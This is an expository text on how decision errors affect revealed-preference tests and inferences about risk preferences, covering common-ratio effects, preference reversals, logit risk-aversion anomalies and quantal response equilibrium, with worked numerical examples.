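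Dembo also proves that if a person makes any errors, the probability that her record is consistent falls to zero as the record grows, provided that her menus keep overlapping in ways that allow contradictions. For example, if each pair of choices independently had a 1% chance of containing a contradiction caused by error, she would pass the exact test 37% of the time with 100 pairs but less than 1% of the time with 500. More data therefore makes the test more likely to wrongly reject a rational person who makes errors.

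### Treating the budgets as a sample

When a shopper's purchases are recorded without error, a longer record is better, because a short one may miss her inconsistencies. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how long the record must be. In their framework, the record contains no errors and the shopper always buys the same bundle at the same prices and income. The only randomness is in which prices and incomes the analyst observes.

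Suppose a shopper is consistent except at 5% of possible prices, where her purchases contradict what she buys at other prices. If we observe her at ten randomly drawn sets of prices, we have about a 60% chance of seeing none of these contradictions. With sixty sets, the chance falls to about 5%.

To turn this idea into a guarantee, Gauthier and colleagues assume that demand is smooth, so that a small change in prices or income can change purchases only by a limited amount, which the analyst must know. Purchases at the observed prices then limit what purchases can be at nearby prices, and with enough observations, any demand function that fits the data must be close to the true one. If the true one is far from rational, the test will probably reject it, and it never rejects a rational shopper. They also calculate how many observations are enough for a chosen level of power. They describe their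 theorems mainly as results about what is possible, since an analyst rarely knows how smooth demand is or how prices are drawn.

Their guarantee for rational shoppers fails once the record contains errors, and Dembo's result applies. An analyst with a long, noisy record will reject rationality for almost everyone if she ignores the errors, and for no one if she allows for them too generously.

Some tests have little power even when spending is recorded without error. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate the generalised axiom shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows.

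Suppose a shopper has the same budget in two weeks and spreads her spending at random over hundreds of goods. The cost of her week 1 bundle at week 2 prices, as a share of her budget, will be close to the average ratio of week 2 prices to week 1 prices. The cost of her week 2 bundle at week 1 prices, as a share of her budget, will be close to the average of the reciprocals of those ratios. She violates the axiom only if both shares are below 1. But if the average of a set of positive numbers is below 1, the average of their reciprocals must be above 1. She will therefore almost always pass, and the analyst would learn very little from that, even if the test made no allowance for noise.

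## How the assumed kind of decision error changes what choices reveal

Dembo's method assumes that every choice has the same chance of being a mistake, whereas in logit mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility between the options grows. An analyst has to make some assumption about mistakes before she can infer preferences from choices. That assumption can determine what she concludes, even if she knows every choice probability exactly. Choices between gambles show this most clearly, because expected utility theory makes sharp predictions about them.

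### Three accounts of a varying choice

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between $16 for sure and an 80% chance of $21, and takes the sure amount 73% of the time. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes three accounts of this behaviour.

In the Fechner model, she has a fixed utility for each option, but a random error distorts her comparison of the two. She chooses x over y with probability F(U(x) − U(y)), where F is an increasing function and F(0) = ½. Logit is the case F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and John Hey and Chris Orme used a normally distributed error in 1994. Under logit with a noise parameter of 1, her choices imply that the sure $16 gives her 1 more unit of utility than the gamble.

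In the constant-error model that David Harless and Colin Camerer proposed in the same year, she also has fixed preferences, but she picks the option she likes less with the same probability in every choice, however strong her preference. Under this model, she prefers the $16 and mistakenly picks the other option 27% of the time.

In Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's random preference model (1995), people make no decision errors. It is a random utility model of one person that draws a new ranking of the options for each choice, and the analyst can require every ranking to obey a theory such as expected utility. Here, the rankings that put the $16 first have a total probability of 73%.

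All three accounts fit her choices from this pair equally well. They make different predictions when the gambles change.

### The common-ratio effect

If we divide both winning chances by four, she chooses between a 25% chance of $16 and a 20% chance of $21. Let winning nothing have a utility of zero. The expected utilities were u(16) and 0.8u(21) in the first choice, and each is a quarter as large in the second. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the sure $16 must therefore also prefer the 25% chance of $16.

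In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, 80% of subjects chose a sure amount over a riskier gamble, but 65% chose the riskier gamble when the chances of winning in both options were scaled down by the same factor. This pattern is the common-ratio effect, one form of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

Now suppose our person does maximise expected utility, with logit error. Scaling down the chances cuts the utility difference from 1 to 0.25 but leaves the noise unchanged. She therefore chooses the safer gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)), or 56%, instead of 73%. An experimenter who saw this 17-point drop might conclude that she violates expected utility.

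The constant-error and random preference models imply 73% both times. Any ranking that obeys expected utility and puts the sure $16 first also puts the 25% chance of $16 first, and in the constant-error model the slip rate does not depend on the gap between the options. The drop from 73% to 56% is strong evidence against expected utility under these two models, but no evidence against it under the Fechner model.

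### Which tests survive the noise

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares two ways of testing expected utility with such pairs. The weak test requires people to choose the safer option with the same probability in both pairs. The strong test requires only that if they choose it at least half the time in one pair, they also do so in the other. Fechner noise can violate the weak test's condition but not the strong test's, because dividing the utility difference by four doesn't change its sign. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the strong test is also fair under a wide range of other models, including some in which the amount of noise differs from pair to pair.

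They also consider Fechner noise a questionable way to model expected utility. It adds a random shock to the utility of each gamble as a whole, so the utilities a person acts on almost never obey the theory, and she sometimes chooses a gamble that is worse in every respect. If we model expected utility with random preferences instead, even the weak test is fair, and the traditional evidence against the theory stands.

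The guarantee for the strong test under Fechner noise assumes that everyone shares one utility function. Suppose that 70% of a group prefer the sure amount by 2 units of utility, the other 30% prefer the gamble by 12, and all of them maximise expected utility with logit error. The safer option's share is then 62% in the first pair and 45% in the scaled-down pair, so the majority choice switches even though nobody's underlying preference changes.

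Even in a mixed group of this kind, the safer option's share after scaling must be at least half its share before. People who prefer the sure amount choose the safer option at least half the time in the scaled-down pair, and people who prefer the riskier gamble choose it by mistake at least as often after scaling as before. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, the safer option's share fell from 80% to 35%, which is only five points below the 40% minimum, or about one standard error with their 95 subjects.

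If we assume only that each person chooses the option she prefers at least half the time, the share of expected-utility maximisers choosing the safer option can fall by up to 50 points. Under this assumption, the 45-point fall that Kahneman and Tversky found is consistent with the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that such a lenient criterion can hardly ever reject expected utility. In their 10,000 simulated experiments on choosers who distort probabilities substantially, it detected the violation in three, compared with 9,727 for the strong test.

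A person's majority choice can also misrepresent her usual preference when two kinds of noise occur together. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, consider a person who chooses between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Her utility for x dollars is x^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice, and she also makes logit errors. Her average α is 0.9, so she is usually averse to risk, yet she takes the gamble 53% of the time. When α is 1.4, the gamble has much higher utility for her than the sure $5, and she takes it 95% of the time. When α is 0.4, she prefers the sure $5, but the gap in utility is small, so she errs more often and takes the gamble 34% of the time.

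Similarly, Bhatia and Loomes show that someone whose probability weights fluctuate evenly around the correct ones can produce the common-ratio effect in her majority choices. The strong test would then reject expected utility for a person who follows it on average.

### Asking for prices instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 online participants for valuations. For example, a subject might name the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as an 80% chance of $25, and then the amount m that makes a 25% chance of m exactly as good as a 20% chance of $25. Under expected utility without noise, the two answers are equal. The common-ratio effect implies a higher answer in the second, scaled-down task, but McGranaghan and colleagues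 found no systematic tendency in that direction. They concluded that noise could explain the effect in choices.

Noise affects valuations too. Suppose a subject's utility for money is its square root, so an 80% chance of $25 has a utility of 4 and is worth $16 to her. An error is equally likely to add 0.25 to that utility or subtract 0.25 from it, so she names $18.06 or $14.06, an average of $16.06. In the scaled-down task the gamble's utility is only 1, so the same error is four times as large relative to it. She names $25 or $9, an average of $17. Her average answers differ in the direction of the common-ratio effect even though she maximises expected utility.

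Comparing how often each of the two answers is higher avoids this problem if the errors are symmetric and independent. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the errors in the two answers can be correlated in any way, expected utility is consistent with any frequency. They also prove that every pair of average valuations is consistent with some combination of risk aversion and symmetric noise.

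These results show that valuations are not a safe test in principle, but they do not show that noise of the required kind affected the actual answers. With square-root utility, for example, the average valuation of an 80% chance of $30 can lie anywhere between $19.20 and $38.40. For the average to reach the top of that range, people would often have to value the gamble at more than $30, the only prize it offers.

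*How common is the common-ratio effect?*, a reanalysis of 143 experimental designs by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Valentyn Panchenko and Andreas Ortmann, found the effect in 59% of them, the reverse effect in 10.5% and neither in the rest. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the same designs, 41% showed the effect and 7% the reverse. Sampling error alone would not produce this nearly six-to-one imbalance, although Fechner noise in a group with varied tastes could account for some of it.

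In the choice data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the switching rate was 10% in each direction, partly because they used a broader range of gambles than earlier experimenters, who mostly set the sure amount at 75% to 100% of the gamble's average payoff, where a switch is most likely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities, and he switched in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. How often the effect appears therefore depends heavily on which gambles the experimenter picks. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since mapped preferences over a wide range of gambles and report regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

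### Using the time people take

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues separated preferences from noise by recording how long each choice took. People decide faster when one option is much better than the other. With lopsided errors, a person could choose the worse option more than half the time, but usually by a narrow margin and therefore slowly. Among her quick choices, she would pick the better option more often. They therefore infer that she prefers x to y only when, for every time limit, she chose x within it at least as often as y. Any model from a very broad class that reproduces such data must give x the higher utility.

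In one experiment, 115 students in Zurich made each choice 11 times. In the three common-ratio problems, 9%, 12% and 14% of the subjects whose preferences could be inferred under the study's criterion preferred the riskier gamble when the alternative was certain. When the chances of winning were scaled down, the figures were 61%, 65% and 52%.

The theorem treats choice frequencies and response times as exact, but 11 answers give only rough estimates of them. If someone decided by tossing a coin, at speeds unrelated to the result, one option would lead in the raw counts at every time limit in 45% of cases, and the criterion would wrongly credit her with a preference. But if most subjects had been tossing coins in the scaled-down choices, which have no certain option, the criterion would have left about half of those cases unsettled, and it settled 86% of them. The experiment is therefore good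 evidence that many people have common-ratio preferences for gambles like these.

### Preference reversal as noise

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered another apparent inconsistency. Subjects choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize, such as a 97% chance of £8, and one with a low chance of a large prize, such as a 31% chance of £32. They also put a money value on each. Many choose the safer bet but give the riskier one the higher value. Far fewer do the opposite.

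Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether simple errors could explain this. Suppose a fraction p of subjects truly prefer the safer bet. All subjects choose the wrong bet with probability r and value the bets in the wrong order with probability s. The share of subjects showing the usual reversal then exceeds the share showing the opposite one by (2p − 1)(s − r). So errors can make the usual reversal more common if most people prefer the safer bet and valuations are wrong more often than choices. With p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and s = 0.4, 27% of subjects show the usual reversal and 15% the opposite.

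The model still restricts the results. Suppose a share a of subjects favours the safer bet both times, a share d favours the riskier bet both times, and shares b and c show the two kinds of reversal. Whatever the error rates, (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c) equals p(1 − p), which must lie between 0 and ¼. If a is 20%, d is 25%, b is 50% and c is 5%, the ratio is −0.25, so no error rates can explain the data. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model.

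Braga notes that a single error rate for valuations is doubtful. If a distracted subject names a random value between zero and the prize for each bet, she will value the £32 bet above the £8 bet 87.5% of the time. Careless valuations would therefore mostly produce the usual kind of reversal.

Braga also tries random preferences, with a new ranking drawn for each choice and each valuation. Some distributions over rankings produce the lopsided pattern, but Braga finds them hard to justify. They also fail to explain why, in some experiments, reversals became about equally common in both directions after subjects had practised and received feedback. Other distributions can explain that result, so random preferences account for both results only if people's tastes change with practice. Random variation probably causes some reversals, but it does not convincingly explain the whole pattern.

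### Which account fits best

Choice experiments count against all three accounts in their pure forms. Random preferences imply that nobody takes a gamble that is plainly worse in every respect, but people occasionally do. Bhatia and Loomes note that Fechner noise implies far more of these choices than experimenters observe. Harless and Camerer's own data were inconsistent with the constant-error model. When Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden compared several combinations of these accounts in 2002, random preferences with a small constant rate of error fitted best.

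Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, measured a model's fit as the largest fraction of the data it could account for. In data on 87 people's choices between pairs of lotteries, a single fixed ranking accounted for 51%, a ranking with a constant rate of random choice for 68%, Luce's rule for 74%, and random preferences that obey expected utility for 78%. They treated the group's choice frequencies as exact probabilities, so sampling error would keep even a true model below 100%.

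### When more risk-averse people take more risks

Economists often use logit to measure how much people dislike risk. A standard formula for the utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or log m when ω = 1, where a higher ω means greater risk aversion. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2015; final version 2018), Apesteguia and Ballester found problems with combining this formula with logit.

In one of their examples, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With logit error and a noise parameter of 1, the formula gives these choice probabilities.

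| Risk aversion ω | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 49% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Up to ω = 0.75, more risk-averse people gamble less, as expected. Above that, they gamble more, because a higher ω makes the utilities smaller. At ω = 5, the sure $5 is still the better option, but only by about 0.22 units of utility, so the same amount of noise now often reverses the preference.

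Even if an analyst knew that a person takes this gamble exactly a third of the time, she could not tell whether that person's ω is about 0.32 or 2. Unless she also changed the noise parameter, no value of ω would fit someone who takes it 10% of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for this utility formula and another common one, the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone.

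They propose a form of random preference model that adds the randomness to ω, the person's risk aversion, instead of to the utilities. On each occasion the person draws a value of ω near her own typical value and takes the gamble if the draw is below about 0.19, so she takes it less often the higher her typical value is. They re-estimated risk aversion from an experiment with 253 subjects. The estimate of ω was 0.66 with error in utility and 0.75 with error in ω. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

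Under this repair, a risk-averse person whose ω never drops below zero would always take $5 over an even chance of $10 or nothing, because every risk-averse ranking puts the safer of two options with the same average payoff first. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) point out in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that the model therefore cannot describe how people differ in such choices, and that analysts often add a separate chance of a mistake.

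Another response is to let the noise differ between people. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, found that this made the standard model's estimates mostly agree with those of the alternatives. But Sung and Wincelberg prove that the anomaly remains after any such adjustment, even if the noise also varies smoothly from menu to menu. In their example, Anne has an ω of 0.8 and Bob an ω of 0.3, and Bob's choices are noisier. Anne chooses a sure $10 over an even chance of $4 or $16 in 65% of cases, and Bob in 62%. Tripling all the amounts reverses the order, with the same estimates implying 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob.

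The curvature of the two utility functions causes the anomalies. For this formula, the ratio of Bob's second derivative to Anne's is proportional to m^(0.8−0.3), which grows without limit as the amounts grow. Sung and Wincelberg prove that anomalies are unavoidable exactly when this ratio has no upper bound. They recommend utility functions that keep the ratio bounded, including mixtures of two functions of the standard kind.

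Keffert and Schweizer think critics go too far in requiring that more risk-averse people always choose the safer option more often. Suppose we add a little risk to a gamble's best outcomes and leave its worst outcome unchanged. A moderately cautious person dislikes the change. An extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so she is nearly indifferent and may reasonably choose almost at random. Keffert and Schweizer would apply the critics' requirement only where the amount of money people would give up for the safer option also rises with risk aversion. This is a fair reply for such pairs, but it does not justify the logit model in the table, where more risk-averse people would always pay more to avoid the gamble.

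### Mistakes in games

In a game, one player's errors change the other players' best choices. Suppose Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins $9 if they play Up and Left, and $1 if they play Down and Right. In the other two cases Column wins $1.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Here, Row plays Up half the time, which leaves Column indifferent, and Column plays Left 10% of the time, which leaves Row indifferent. Row's $9 prize does not affect how often Row plays Up.

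Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (1995), which *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes as a coherent model of mistakes, replaces best replies with noisy ones. In the logit version, each player chooses by the logit formula, using the average payoff of each action given the other player's actual probabilities. If Row plays Up with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, then Up is worth 9q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q. Left is worth 1 − p to Column and Right is worth p. With a noise parameter of 1,

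p = 1/(1 + e^(1−10q)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(2p−1)).

The solution is p = 0.89 and q = 0.31, so the $9 prize does make Row more likely to choose Up in this model. The solution approaches the Nash equilibrium as the noise falls to zero, and an even split for both players as it grows.

The model has fitted many experiments well, but *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that a good fit can be very weak evidence for it. If the analyst can freely choose the distribution of errors, the model can fit any choice probabilities in any game of this kind. This remains true even under some strong restrictions on the errors.

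For example, suppose Row chooses between Up and Down. Up pays Row an average of $2 more than Down, given how Column plays, yet Row plays Up only 1% of the time. Suppose also that the error favours Down by $3 with probability 0.99 and Up by $297 with probability 0.01. The error then averages zero, and Row plays Up exactly 1% of the time. Similar error distributions can produce any other choice probability, for Row or Column. More data from the same game cannot help test the model, because it already fits the exact probabilities.

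Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already responded to an earlier version of this result by restricting the responses instead of the errors. They require four properties:

- Continuity: a small change in payoffs changes the choice probabilities only a little.
- Interiority: every action has a positive probability, which is Luce's positivity condition again.
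- Responsiveness: an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher average payoff is more likely than one with a lower average payoff.

Monotonicity excludes the lopsided errors in the example, because Row rarely played Up even though it paid more. It also limits how often each player can choose each action in our game. If Column played Left at most 10% of the time, Up would pay Row no more than Down, so Row would play Up at most half the time. Left would then pay Column at least as much as Right, so Column would play Left at least half the time, which is a contradiction. Column must therefore play Left more than 10% of the time, so Row must play Up more than half the time, and Column must play Left less than half the time. These limits exclude 80% of all possible combinations of p and q.

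For each point in the remaining fifth, there is a regular response function that fits it. *M Equilibrium* (2018) similarly observes that, in games generally, varying the response function covers essentially the whole region these models allow. Logit permits only a single curve through that region, so it is much easier to refute, but only for an analyst willing to assume that form of error.

An analyst can also make the model testable by requiring the same errors in several games. Suppose errors of $3 in favour of Down lead Row to play Up only 1% of the time when Up pays $2 more. With the same errors, Row would play Up every time if it paid $4 more, because a $3 error would no longer outweigh the difference.
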